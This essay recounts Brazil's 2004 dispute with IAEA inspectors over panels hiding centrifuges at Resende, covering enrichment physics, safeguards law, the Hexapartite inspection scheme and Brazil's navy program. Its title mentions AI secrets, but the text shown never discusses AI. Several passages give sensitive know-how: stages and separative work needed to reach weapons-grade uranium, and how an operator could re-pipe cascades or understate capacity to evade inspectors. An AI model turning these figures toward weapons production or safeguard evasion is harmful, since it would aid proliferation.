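# Brazil's covered centrifuges at Resende: the 2004 dispute with IAEA inspectors and what it suggests about AI secrets

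## What inspectors must check at a centrifuge plant, and why the machines are secret

In February and March 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, see the centrifuges in its new uranium enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Panels hid the machines, and Brazil said it was protecting its own technology. According to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, the two sides agreed in November on a way to check the plant with part of the machinery still covered. The dispute was over how much an inspector has to see to know what such a plant is making, which depends on how centrifuges work.

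### How centrifuges enrich uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most power reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Reactor fuel usually has 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%. International rules classify uranium below 20% as low-enriched and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched. The two isotopes react chemically in almost the same way, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight.

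The plant takes in uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that becomes a gas when warmed. Each centrifuge has a thin upright cylinder, the rotor, which spins in a vacuum inside a sealed casing, with its wall moving faster than sound. The spinning presses the gas outward. Molecules with uranium-238 are less than 1% heavier than those with uranium-235, so they crowd slightly more toward the wall and leave the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. The gas also circulates slowly along the wall and back along the axis, which builds up this small difference over the rotor's length. Thin tubes called scoops draw off slightly enriched gas at one end and slightly depleted gas at the other.

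A single machine does very little, so plants join many of them with pipes into a cascade. Each stage passes its enriched gas up to the next stage and its depleted gas back down. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a plant in which every stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2. Eleven stages multiply it by about 7.4, which takes natural uranium from 0.71% to 5.05% uranium-235. Four further stages at the bottom strip the leftover gas, called tails, down to 0.29%. Each machine holds only about ten grams of uranium, so each stage needs many machines running side by side. A cascade in this model has 1,000 machines.

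Engineers measure the capacity of a machine or a plant in separative work units (SWU). The unit combines the amount of uranium processed with the difference in enrichment between the product and the tails, so enriching a lot of uranium slightly can take as much work as enriching a little of it greatly. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes early, when tonnes of uranium-238 still have to be removed. In an idealized calculation by Goldston and colleagues, producing enough for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU starting from eight tonnes of natural uranium, and about 1,200 starting from 0.6 tonnes already enriched to 5%. For a state with a stock of ordinary reactor-grade uranium, about three quarters of the work is therefore already done.

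A plant can use the same kind of centrifuge to enrich uranium from 5% to 90%, because the final level depends on how the machines are piped together. If each stage raises the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by a factor of 1.2, about 28 more stages in series would be enough, each handling far less gas than the stages before. A mid-1980s IAEA account of its own methods says an operator could rearrange the gas flow so that fewer centrifuges run in parallel and more in series, or collect the product and send it through again in batches.

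Goldston and colleagues consider a version of the rearrangement that leaves each cascade intact, using a unit of ten cascades designed to make 5% uranium. Nine of them enrich 5% uranium to about 34%, and the tenth enriches that to 94%. Starting with a stored month's output of 5% uranium, the unit makes enough for 1.7 bombs in three days of running, plus the time needed for re-piping. These figures are a rough guide, and they describe a large unit that could fuel nearly four big reactors. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test* (2005), put Resende's expected output at enough fuel for one.

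### What a state agrees to

Brazil joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1998. Members other than the five recognized nuclear powers promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, which use accounting, measurements, cameras, seals and inspections to check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. In return they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which Brazil interprets as including enrichment.

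The IAEA cannot impose inspections by itself. Its Statute lets it apply safeguards when states request them (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), so a state's duties come from the agreement it has signed. For most NPT members that is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its territory or under its control, and the IAEA agrees to protect sensitive technology and commercial secrets while it checks. Brazil's agreement is the Quadripartite Agreement, in force since 1994, which it shares with Argentina and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency.

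In the 2004 dispute, Brazil and the IAEA could each cite the Quadripartite Agreement. Morrison points to Article 4, under which safeguards should avoid hampering economic and technological development and respect the need to preserve technological secrets. Another clause limits the IAEA to the minimum information consistent with its responsibilities. But Article 2 gives the agency the right and the duty to do whatever verification requires.

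The agreement also lets inspectors examine a plant's design, starting before any uranium arrives. The state has to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, list what the state must eventually supply: the plant's purpose and nominal capacity, the general layout of its equipment, the path nuclear material takes through it, and the procedures for measuring that material. Inspectors then compare the building with the drawings. They may photograph the construction and later walk through with detailed plans, looking for features missing from the drawings that could be used for undeclared production. They re-examine the design information at least once a year.

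For each plant the IAEA and the state also negotiate a "facility attachment", which specifies the instruments inspectors may use, how often they use them and where any cameras go. Brazil had already accepted safeguards in principle, but in 2004 it disputed how they should work inside one hall.

### What inspectors have to rule out

An operator could abuse an enrichment plant by removing some of the declared uranium, by running undeclared uranium through the machines to make extra product, or by enriching uranium above the declared level. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA aims to catch such abuse within a year if it involves 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, and within a month if it involves 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium.

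Inspectors detect the removal of declared uranium mostly through accounting. They compare the uranium that entered the plant with what left and what remains, and call the gap "material unaccounted for". Once a year they check the whole inventory, which can take ten inspectors five days at a large plant, and they make shorter visits in between. They weigh the steel cylinders that hold the uranium, measure radiation through the cylinder walls and send samples to a laboratory. The IAEA aims to have every receipt and shipment available for checking and to verify at least 20% of the flow, chosen at random. If the gap approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the agency can ask for more checks.

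An operator might try to deceive inspectors by filling a cylinder with natural uranium instead of enriched, or by borrowing cylinders from another plant for the inspection. To counter this, inspectors measure the cylinders' contents and inspect both plants at the same time, according to the IAEA's 1980s account. They can do almost all of this without seeing a centrifuge, because the cascades hold little uranium at any moment and most of the inventory is in cylinders outside them.

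Undeclared feed is harder to detect by weighing, because the accounts still balance if neither the extra uranium going in nor the extra product coming out is recorded. Inspectors can look for cylinders, valves or pipes that should not be there. At some plants the IAEA also compares the separative work implied by the declared uranium with the plant's designed capacity, and a plant that seems to be doing much less work than it could invites questions. The comparison is reliable only if the capacity figure is accurate, so an operator who understates what the machines can do gains room for secret production.

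Enrichment above the declared level leaves more physical traces. The 1980s account lists altered piping, additional feed or withdrawal points, a radiation field characteristic of highly enriched uranium, and an unusual ratio of product to tails. Inside the hall, inspectors can compare the pipes with reference photographs and hold a radiation detector to a pipe to estimate how enriched the gas inside is. Since 1996 the IAEA has also wiped surfaces and analyzed the dust for particles enriched above the declared level.

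Unannounced inspections can reveal changes that a plant has not declared, as one did at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant dug into a mountain. On 21 January 2023, inspectors there found that Iran had changed, without declaring it, the connection between two clusters of centrifuges enriching uranium to as much as 60%, according to Dawn's *IAEA accuses Tehran of ‘changing enrichment setup’* (2023). The IAEA told its members, as quoted by the International Crisis Group, that this was inconsistent with Iran's obligations and undermined the agency's ability to adjust its safeguards at the plant. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the report incorrect.

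### What a visitor could learn by looking

Governments guard centrifuges both from commercial rivals and from states that want a bomb. Urenco, the largest European enrichment company, grew out of a treaty between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, and Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) describe those governments as responsible for protecting its highly sensitive machines. That protection failed. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, recounts reports that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, was helping Pakistan develop nuclear weapons. Early in 2004, as inspectors were arriving at Resende, Khan admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

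The outside of a centrifuge can reveal something about its design and output. Output rises with the rotor's length and wall speed, which depends on its diameter and rate of spin. The ratio of length to diameter also indicates whether the rotor must pass through resonances on its way to full speed. These are speeds at which it bends and shakes and can destroy itself, and getting a long rotor safely through them is among the harder problems in centrifuge engineering. The casing hides the rotor, but its height and width limit how long and wide the rotor can be. The ends of the casing may hint at how the bearings hold the rotor upright with almost no friction. Brazil's claim to originality rested on its bearings. Squassoni and Fite report that the design used two magnetic bearings where others used one.

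The piping can also reveal how well the centrifuges perform. Someone who knows that a cascade enriches natural uranium to 5% and counts eleven stages between feed and product can calculate the gain of 1.2 per stage. Someone who knows the plant's output and counts the machines can estimate the output of each.

Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not need to verify the sensitive internal design of the rotors, bearings, scoops and housings. Inspectors do need to trace the header pipes, the larger lines that carry gas into and out of each cascade, from one end to the other. In the same guide, Durst and colleagues ask designers to label these pipes and leave them open to inspection. This is difficult because the pipes are in the same hall as the casings an operator wants to hide.

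The IAEA's 2019 guide, written long after the Resende dispute, suggests marked inspection routes that let inspectors see the piping they need to check while keeping proprietary equipment out of sight. It accepts curtains or covers only where restricting access to the location cannot adequately protect the secret.

### The Hexapartite bargain

Governments had already argued over inspectors' access to enrichment plants in the 1970s. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. The operator accepted inspections outside the centrifuge hall, but the official says these could not assure anyone that uranium was not being diverted or enriched further. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards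 Project*, finds that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a common approach for more than a decade. Around 1980 the IAEA wrote in its bulletin that it had no experience of safeguarding enrichment plants.

In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) opened talks with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. The six disagreed even about the purpose of NPT safeguards. West Germany and Japan disputed the American view that inspectors should also look for undeclared material and activities. The three Urenco governments also disagreed with one another. Walker's documents show that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo on their own.

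One option was to keep inspectors out of the cascade hall and monitor everything that crossed its boundary. Safeguards agreements permit something like this, since a state may draw a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. In its 1980s account, the IAEA judged that such "perimeter control" would be complex, costly and intrusive. The project chose to let inspectors inside on a limited number of surprise visits. In *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1983), a summary of the project's report, Menzel calls this "limited-frequency unannounced access" and says the participants, after two and a half years of study, thought it the best solution for commercial plants in NPT states.

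Under the scheme, the IAEA asks to enter the cascade hall and normally gets in within two hours. It makes four to fourteen visits a year, depending on how long the operator would need to re-pipe the plant and produce a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors compare the piping with photographs and drawings, look for unreported feed or withdrawal equipment, and test the gas in the pipes. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a 1987 conference paper, describes the test as "go/no-go", meaning it shows whether the gas is below 20% uranium-235.

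The operator keeps a good deal hidden from inspectors. The casings conceal the rotors, bearings and scoops. Cameras generally stay out of the cascade hall, and the reference photographs stay at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal jointly. Operators may also conceal instrument displays that would reveal how the machines run. The IAEA's rules provide for gas sampling from the cascades, but Durst and colleagues say operators seldom allow it. The two hours are a compromise, long enough to put some things out of sight but too short to restore a re-piped cascade. They were reportedly not long enough for Brazil, because the parts it wanted to shield belonged to the machines themselves.

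Squassoni and Fite relay the complaint that the IAEA does not verify how much separation each centrifuge can perform, so an operator can understate the plant's throughput and use the spare capacity to make undeclared low-enriched uranium. Of the weaknesses critics have found in the arrangement, this seems the most serious for a case like Resende. An inspector who could see the casings might roughly estimate a machine's size and power, but the Hexapartite approach provided no way to confirm the estimate, and covering the casings rules out even a rough one.

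With twelve visits a year, inspectors could also arrive too late. Goldston and colleagues describe a scenario in which the plant produces bomb material after three days of running. They add that an operator could hide the re-piping by reporting that part of the plant was off line for maintenance. If that happened often, the IAEA would find it onerous to send inspectors each time. The agency acknowledges in its 2019 guide that making a significant quantity of material could take less time than planners had previously considered, and it lists additions to the original model, including instruments that measure flow and enrichment in the pipes.

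The go/no-go test is also coarse, since a plant declared for 5% enrichment could run at 15% and still pass, though swipe samples have made such violations easier to detect since the 1990s. Unannounced access covers only the plant a state has declared, so finding a hidden second plant depended on other tools, chiefly the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model.

Brazil took no part in these negotiations. When the project finished in February 1983, Brazil had not yet joined the NPT, and its navy was developing centrifuges in a secret program that was not subject to IAEA inspection.

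## How Brazil built its own centrifuge and first covered it, 1953 to 2003

Brazil spent about twenty-five years trying to get enrichment technology from other countries before its navy began building centrifuges. Other governments blocked most of those attempts. By 2004, when foreign inspectors asked to look at the machines at Resende, many Brazilians believed the country had built them because nobody would sell it the technology.

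### Refused abroad

In 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that his scientists had mastered nuclear fusion. The claim was false, but Argentina was Brazil's main rival, and Brazil set up a national research council to develop nuclear energy. Squassoni and Fite write that in 1953 an agent of the council secretly persuaded several West German scientists to build centrifuges for Brazil. British occupation authorities, working with the United States, stopped the delivery.

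Accounts of what came next differ. Kassenova's *An Evolving Identity* (2014), based largely on interviews with Brazilian officials and experts, says only that the United States blocked the transfer of three machines. Squassoni and Fite cite sources who say Brazil did get three German centrifuges in the 1950s. Renata Dalaqua, in a 2019 article on the centrifuge's place in Brazilian politics, calls the machines obsolete but thinks they may have helped later research.

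In 1971 the American company Westinghouse agreed to build Brazil's first nuclear power plant, Angra 1, and the United States guaranteed enriched uranium to run it. Brazil also wanted to make the fuel itself, but Westinghouse refused to supply the technology and instead offered more reactors if they ran on American fuel. Around 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts and declared its commitments to 45 foreign reactors "conditional", and Angra 1 lost its guarantee. Carlos Feu Alvim, later the first Brazilian secretary of ABACC, told Kassenova that this was when "we became aware of the importance of autonomy".

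Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to build up to eight reactors and to transfer the technology for the whole fuel cycle. Brazil wanted centrifuges, but West Germany needed the consent of its Urenco partners, and the Dutch refused. The United States and the Soviet Union were also pressing the Germans to keep enrichment technology out of the deal. Brazil instead got an experimental enrichment method called the jet nozzle.

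A jet-nozzle plant mixes uranium hexafluoride with a large amount of a light gas such as hydrogen and blows the mixture at high speed around a tightly curved wall. Heavier molecules drift toward the wall, as they do in a centrifuge, and a sharp edge splits the stream in two. The plant needs no centrifuges, but its compressors have to push all the light gas through every stage along with the uranium, so it uses a great deal of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Feu Alvim says Brazil's own scientists opposed the method. A government commission reported in 1986 that the plant, at Resende, had cost $280 million. Its operators shut down the pilot cascade before it had enriched any uranium.

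President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, offered Brazil a guaranteed fuel supply if it would postpone enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel) indefinitely. Foreign minister Antonio Azeredo da Silveira advised against accepting. In a letter to Brazil's president that Kassenova quotes, he argued that nobody could foresee what conditions the suppliers might attach later, and that Brazil would spend huge sums only to end up "in a permanent situation of dependence". In 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred significant nuclear exports to any country that did not accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Brazil did not accept them, so the law cut off American supply.

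Some Brazilian scholars see this record as a deliberate strategy by the great powers. Gabriel (2025), in *The Middle Power Trap and the Struggle for Status*, a book from a foundation linked to Brazil's foreign ministry, argues that they used nonproliferation rules and informal pressure to make rising states behave like compliant middle powers. The German episode fits this account fairly well, but the fuel crisis fits less well because Kassenova traces it mainly to American quarrels over privatizing enrichment, which led to more orders than the plants could fill. Washington also had grounds for suspicion, since Brazil's military government rejected the NPT and claimed a right to set off peaceful nuclear explosions, which is how India described its 1974 test.

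### The navy's secret program

In 1979 the military government secretly started a second nuclear program, which participants call the "autonomous" program and critics call the "parallel" program. Brazil's safeguards agreements at the time covered only specific projects with the United States and Germany (IAEA Bulletin, 1994), so no agreement it had signed required the new program to accept IAEA inspection. Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister from 1979 to 1984, wanted an exclusively national effort so that no treaty could restrict it.

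American and German policy had therefore helped produce a less visible program. Brazil had accepted safeguards on what it bought from Germany, so inspectors could have checked a German centrifuge plant, but they had no right to enter the navy's laboratories. Selling Brazil centrifuges would not necessarily have been safer, since Brazilian engineers might have copied them.

Each armed service had its own project. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the army chose graphite reactors, which are suited to making plutonium, while the air force worked on laser enrichment, and only the navy succeeded. The navy wanted a nuclear-powered submarine and needed fuel for it. The naval engineer Othon Pinheiro da Silva led the work at IPEN, a nuclear research institute in São Paulo, with 60 engineers and 120 technicians. Only four-star admirals knew every part of the project.

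The team built its first centrifuge in 1981, enriched its first traces of uranium in September 1982 and had nine machines running two years later. João Roberto Martins Filho, a Brazilian defense analyst, told Kassenova that the navy hurried because it sensed the military regime was ending. Brazil imported some parts and about 200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride from China, and critics later suspected that the design was also partly foreign.

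Historians still disagree about whether the program was meant to produce a bomb. José Sarney, who in 1985 became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades, said in 2005 that the military had sought nuclear weapons. The Brazilian historian Matias Spektor, whom Kassenova cites, found that the military offered the country's leaders a weapons option at least three times but never got approval. Other archival work traces those offers to groups in the air force. On present evidence, the navy did not intend to build a bomb, but its centrifuges were the only part of the program that could have supplied the uranium for one.

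On 4 September 1987 Sarney announced that Brazil had mastered enrichment. According to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear threats, IPEN had allegedly made only several kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2%. The navy minister told a newspaper that the navy was the "father of the child", and the program's motto was "Our own technology is independence". Dalaqua argues that the centrifuge gave its makers political authority, which let them present their policy preferences, including that Brazil regulate itself, as requirements of national autonomy.

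Other governments' earlier refusals to share their centrifuges also gave the navy a reason to keep its own design secret. Those governments could hardly expect to see Brazil's, and some of them had companies that sold enrichment. In October 1993, when the IAEA was about to gain access to the navy's plants, Maximiano da Fonseca publicly criticized the agency's inspections. Two years later the navy invited journalists to its nuclear sites but kept them out of the building where it made the centrifuges. One newspaper described the secret as more commercial than military.

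The first plant outside the laboratory was at Aramar, the navy's research center in Iperó, São Paulo state. Construction began in 1987, and the plant opened the next year with 48 centrifuges. The authorities said it would make uranium enriched to 5% for power, research and submarine reactors. In 1989 they announced that its first module had made small amounts at 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium.

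### Opening the program to inspection

Brazil began opening its program to Argentina before opening it to the IAEA. The two countries had quarreled for years over a dam that Brazil was building with Paraguay on a shared river system. They settled the dispute in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when both had military governments. In 1985 Sarney and Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy. They said cooperation would, among other things, help them cope with the growing difficulty of buying nuclear equipment and materials abroad. Suppliers had refused Argentina too, so the grievance that drove Brazil's secret program also helped the two rivals trust each other. In 1988 Sarney's government arranged for Alfonsín to tour the enrichment plant at Aramar, which the IAEA then had no right to inspect.

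Brazil's new constitution, adopted the same year, allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello went to an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. There he exposed a shaft that the military had secretly prepared for a nuclear test and shoveled dirt into it. His government ended the army's reactor project and the air force's laser project. The navy's program lost funding but survived, in part because Collor chose one of its main supporters, Admiral Mário César Flores, as navy minister.

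On 18 July 1991, in Guadalajara, Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. The agreement created a common system for accounting for nuclear material and an agency, ABACC, to run it. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, so the country with the most reason to worry about a plant inspects it. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors and 75 facilities under safeguards, and it carried out 119 inspections.

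A system run by Brazil and Argentina could reassure each of them, but other governments might doubt it, especially if they feared the two were cooperating. On 13 December 1991 both countries and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA. Its preamble, reproduced in Portuguese in ABACC's *Acordo Quadripartite* (2016), starts from the two countries' own accounting system, and the agreement adds IAEA checks to that system.

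Brazil and Argentina modeled ABACC on Euratom. According to Squassoni and Fite, ABACC and the IAEA wanted to avoid duplicating work, but the IAEA needed its own measurements to reach independent conclusions. Doing both is harder when inspectors can see less of a plant, because the agencies have less evidence to share.

The agreement took effect in March 1994, four years before Brazil joined the NPT. It replaced the older agreements, which had covered only particular installations, according to *Regime Internacional de Não Proliferação Nuclear* (2010), an article in a Brazilian navy review. For the first time the IAEA could inspect what the navy had built. In May 1994 Brazil also became a full party to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, according to Peixoto (2010) in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*.

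By the time Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, its government considered the question of inspections settled. Squassoni and Fite list three assumptions behind the decision to join: Brazil would take on no new safeguards duties, the treaty would guarantee its right to peaceful nuclear energy, and it could keep and expand its nuclear industry. Brazil would therefore see a request for extra safeguards at a new plant as a change in the terms.

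### The covered machines at Aramar

Before the 2004 dispute, Brazil had already hidden centrifuges from inspectors with the IAEA's consent. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Palmer and Milhollin, 2004), a *Science* article critical of Brazil's position, reports that the IAEA had let the navy shield a group of centrifuges "for several years" at a pilot plant that was enriching uranium. The article gives neither the plant's name nor a starting date, but the navy's pilot plant was Aramar. The IAEA gained the right to inspect Aramar in March 1994, so the arrangement must fall between then and 2004.

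The terms are known only in outline. The machines stayed behind a screen, and inspectors relied on measuring the uranium entering and leaving the plant, then judging whether the amount unaccounted for was plausible. Palmer and Milhollin saw that if the IAEA could vouch for the pilot plant without seeing its centrifuges, Brazil could ask why the agency needed to see them at Resende. They answered that the pilot plant had few machines, so little uranium could go missing there, while at Resende the unexplained amount could be considerable.

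Rough arithmetic partly supports them. Aramar had about 800 centrifuges by 1995. Brazilian machines of the mid-2000s reportedly performed a little over 10 SWU a year each, and the earlier ones probably performed less, so the whole plant could perform perhaps 8,000 SWU a year. That is enough to make about a tonne of 5% uranium, containing some 55 kilograms of uranium-235, which is less than the IAEA's detection goal of 75 kilograms. Palmer and Milhollin put the capacity of the first cascade at Resende alone at 20,000 SWU a year, and that of the whole plant at 100,000 by 2010.

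With different piping and a supply of undeclared uranium, a plant of 8,000 SWU a year could in principle have made enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in seven or eight months, based on Goldston and colleagues' figure of 5,000 SWU per bomb. Scales at the declared entry and exit would not have shown it. Swipe samples might have, because particles can escape past a screen, but Palmer and Milhollin do not say whether inspectors took any at the pilot plant. Aramar was therefore a weaker precedent than it looked. It was small enough for the IAEA to accept some uncertainty about reactor-grade uranium, but large enough for the hidden piping to matter.

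### A commercial plant with the navy's machines

The navy's nuclear budget shrank through the 1990s, and the program then gained a civilian customer. On 11 July 2000, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), the state company that makes fuel for Brazil's reactors, signed a contract with the navy's technology center for a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. The navy's centrifuges would go to the site where the German jet-nozzle process had failed. INB had taken over the company responsible for the jet-nozzle plant in 1994.

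The navy leases the centrifuge technology to INB rather than selling it. Kassenova describes Brazil as the only country without nuclear weapons in which the military leases such technology to the civilian program. Under this arrangement, INB would run the plant and deal with inspectors, while the secrets in the cascade hall belonged to the navy. Because INB did not own the technology, it could not decide alone whether keeping the machines hidden was worth a dispute with the IAEA.

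The business case was weak. INB said in 2000 that it would make a profit only if Brazil finished a third reactor, Angra 3, and INB could sell fuel abroad. Some estimates put the savings from making fuel for the two existing reactors at $10 million to $12 million a year. Because the plant depended on exports, Brazil had a commercial reason to guard its design, but the plant's supporters valued it mainly for the independence promised in the navy's motto.

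In October 2003 Odair Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, announced that the country was joining the small group of countries that enrich uranium on an industrial scale. The new plant had not yet taken in any uranium, and Brazil and the IAEA still had to agree on how to inspect it.

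## The dispute and the agreement, February to November 2004

According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004), Brazil and ABACC's staff had agreed on an inspection plan for Resende in September 2003, before the dispute began. ABACC's governing commission then asked specialists in sensitive plants to review the plan. They met in February 2004 and recommended extra measures, which the commission approved in April and Brazil accepted. Two of the commission's four members, Odair Gonçalves, head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, and Antonio Guerreiro, a director at its Foreign Ministry, also argued Brazil's case against the IAEA that year. The other two were from Argentina, Brazil's old rival, so ABACC's approval had Argentina's consent but was not independent.

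The IAEA had not accepted the plan, and it is unclear how much the two sides were talking. Gutierres and Malavolta (2004), in *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities*, report that Eduardo Campos, Brazil's science and technology minister, said there was a break in the negotiations from June 2003 to September 2004. ABACC also says the talks restarted that September. Yet in April 2004 the Foreign Ministry said that negotiations with the IAEA were under way. Officials may have kept in touch informally, but there seem to have been no formal talks during the inspectors' first visits of 2004.

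### Panels around the machines

IAEA inspectors went to Resende in February 2004 and again in March, while Brazil was still building the plant. Their main task at that stage was to compare the building with the design information Brazil had supplied. In the *Washington Post* article *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*, Slevin (2004) reports that specialists who had been inside described newly built walls, and coverings draped over the equipment.

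An unnamed Brazilian official gives the fullest physical description in NotiSur's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004), an article from a University of New Mexico news service. Panels about two meters high surrounded the centrifuges. Brazil later offered to lower them slightly to let inspectors see the tubes running to and from the machines, so at full height the panels must have hidden those tubes too. Morrison says the panels concealed both rotors and casings, but a casing hides its rotor anyway. The panels therefore hid the casings and the piping from inspectors, and the piping mattered more to their checks.

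Brazil first argued that inspectors did not need to see any of this. A senior Brazilian diplomat told Slevin that inspectors could run sensitive tests on the plant's surroundings and on the uranium going into and out of the centrifuges. The diplomat said that visual access was "not indispensable" and that the IAEA had political motives for insisting on it. Brazil was asking for roughly the arrangement the IAEA had accepted at Aramar.

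Gonçalves made that argument in an interview for *Brazil's Enrichment To Go On* (Braun 2005). He said Aramar had the same panels and inspectors had no problem with them, so Brazil built Resende the same way. In his account, the IAEA changed its mind after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and told Brazil it was no longer happy with covered centrifuges. The link to the attacks is his own explanation, and Resende's size would have been reason enough for the agency to reconsider. ABACC's records partly support him. In 2004 the IAEA joined four unannounced inspections of the enrichment installations at Aramar and made a fifth without ABACC, so it was still inspecting Aramar while it objected to the arrangements at Resende.

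The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges, as it did at enrichment plants elsewhere. Its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said the agency needed visual access to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert nuclear technology from the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004). Diplomats told Slevin that the IAEA also wanted to know where Brazil's program had obtained its equipment, because it was investigating nuclear supply networks, including A. Q. Khan's. A clear view of the pipes might be enough to guard against diversion, but to trace the equipment, inspectors would have had to look at the machines themselves, which Brazil refused to allow.

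The two hours' notice for unannounced inspections helps explain why Brazil wanted fixed panels. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil doubted it could shield the proprietary parts of its centrifuges in that time. With permanent panels, the operator has nothing left to cover when inspectors arrive. This explanation fits ABACC's statement that the procedure it worked out with Brazil in 2004 was meant to help particularly during unannounced inspections.

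### The story of 4 April and Brazil's denial

Slevin's article appeared on the *Post*'s front page on Sunday 4 April. Its first sentence said Brazil had refused to let inspectors examine the enrichment plant, but further down it said inspectors had gone to Resende and found significant portions of the plant and its contents hidden. Diplomats in Vienna described an impasse. On the same day UPI's *Brazil keeping nuclear inspectors at bay* (2004), a short wire summary, repeated both versions. The *New York Times* and CNN also reported the story.

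The Ministry of Science and Technology denied that Brazil was hindering the inspectors. According to Agência Brasil, the government news agency, the ministry said that inspectors had visited in February and March and that only the centrifuge area had been closed to them. On 5 April the Foreign Ministry issued a longer note, reproduced by Agência Brasil (2004). It said that any inspection procedure had to let inspectors control the nuclear material effectively while allowing Brazil to protect its technological secrets and commercial interests. The ministry added that ABACC had already accepted Brazil's proposed procedures, that the plant would enrich uranium only to 5%, and that comparisons with countries caught in secret nuclear activities were unacceptable.

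Later accounts disagree about whether Brazil kept inspectors out of the plant or only away from the centrifuges. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), a report from the French agency AFP, says that Brazil denied them access to the facility in February and March. Squassoni and Fite also mention two reported denials of access early in the year. The *Science* article *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* cites a wire story of 5 April with the headline "Brazil refuses to let UN inspectors into nuclear facility". That story came out a day after the *Post*'s and may have been based on it. But the defense minister, José Viegas, said in October that Brazil had "never refused to open" Resende, according to Brazzil, an English-language news site. Gonçalves told Braun the same thing in 2005.

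The narrower version is better supported. The *Post* itself placed inspectors at Resende, and ABACC lists work it did there with the IAEA during 2004. The two agencies took the first swipe samples from surfaces and watched workers pour concrete for the centrifuge bases of a second module. Technicians also temporarily installed two IAEA cameras at the station where uranium would enter and leave the cascades. ABACC does not date these activities within the year, so some may have come after the dispute eased. It is also unclear whether Brazil let the inspectors into the cascade hall in February and March, where they would have faced the panels, or stopped them at its door.

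The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, dates the start of the dispute to April 2004 instead, probably because the *Post* made it public that month. The association says inspectors arrived then and Brazil confined them to the plant's vicinity and to monitoring uranium as it entered and left. But the plant held no uranium that month, and the description fits the system Brazil was proposing for the future better than it fits any visit.

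### A promise in Brasília, and why the IAEA could wait

On 14 April American and Brazilian officials met in Brasília for the first session of a joint committee on nuclear energy cooperation. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, led the American delegation, and Guerreiro led the Brazilian one. A confidential cable from the US Embassy in Brasília, *Brazil and U.S. Hold Frank, Constructive Talks on Nuclear Non-Nonproliferation Issues* (2004), records what they said about Resende. Wolf urged Brazil to speed up its discussions with the IAEA. Guerreiro answered that it was too early to place the plant under safeguards because it was not yet operating. He said he had "complete confidence" that the discussions would produce an agreement.

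The embassy paid most attention to Brazil's willingness to promise, categorically and on the record, that it would have an agreement with the IAEA before the plant began operating. The embassy took this as evidence that the agency's pressure was working.

That promise made the plant's opening depend on the IAEA's consent. Guerreiro was right that safeguards on nuclear material had not yet begun. Squassoni and Fite explain that, in a country without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA applies them only once such material enters the plant. Until then, inspectors could check only the design. Once uranium arrived, Brazil would have to let the agency check all of it effectively. Starting the cascades with no agreed way to do this would have looked like a breach of Brazil's treaty obligations, when other governments were already comparing Brazil with Iran.

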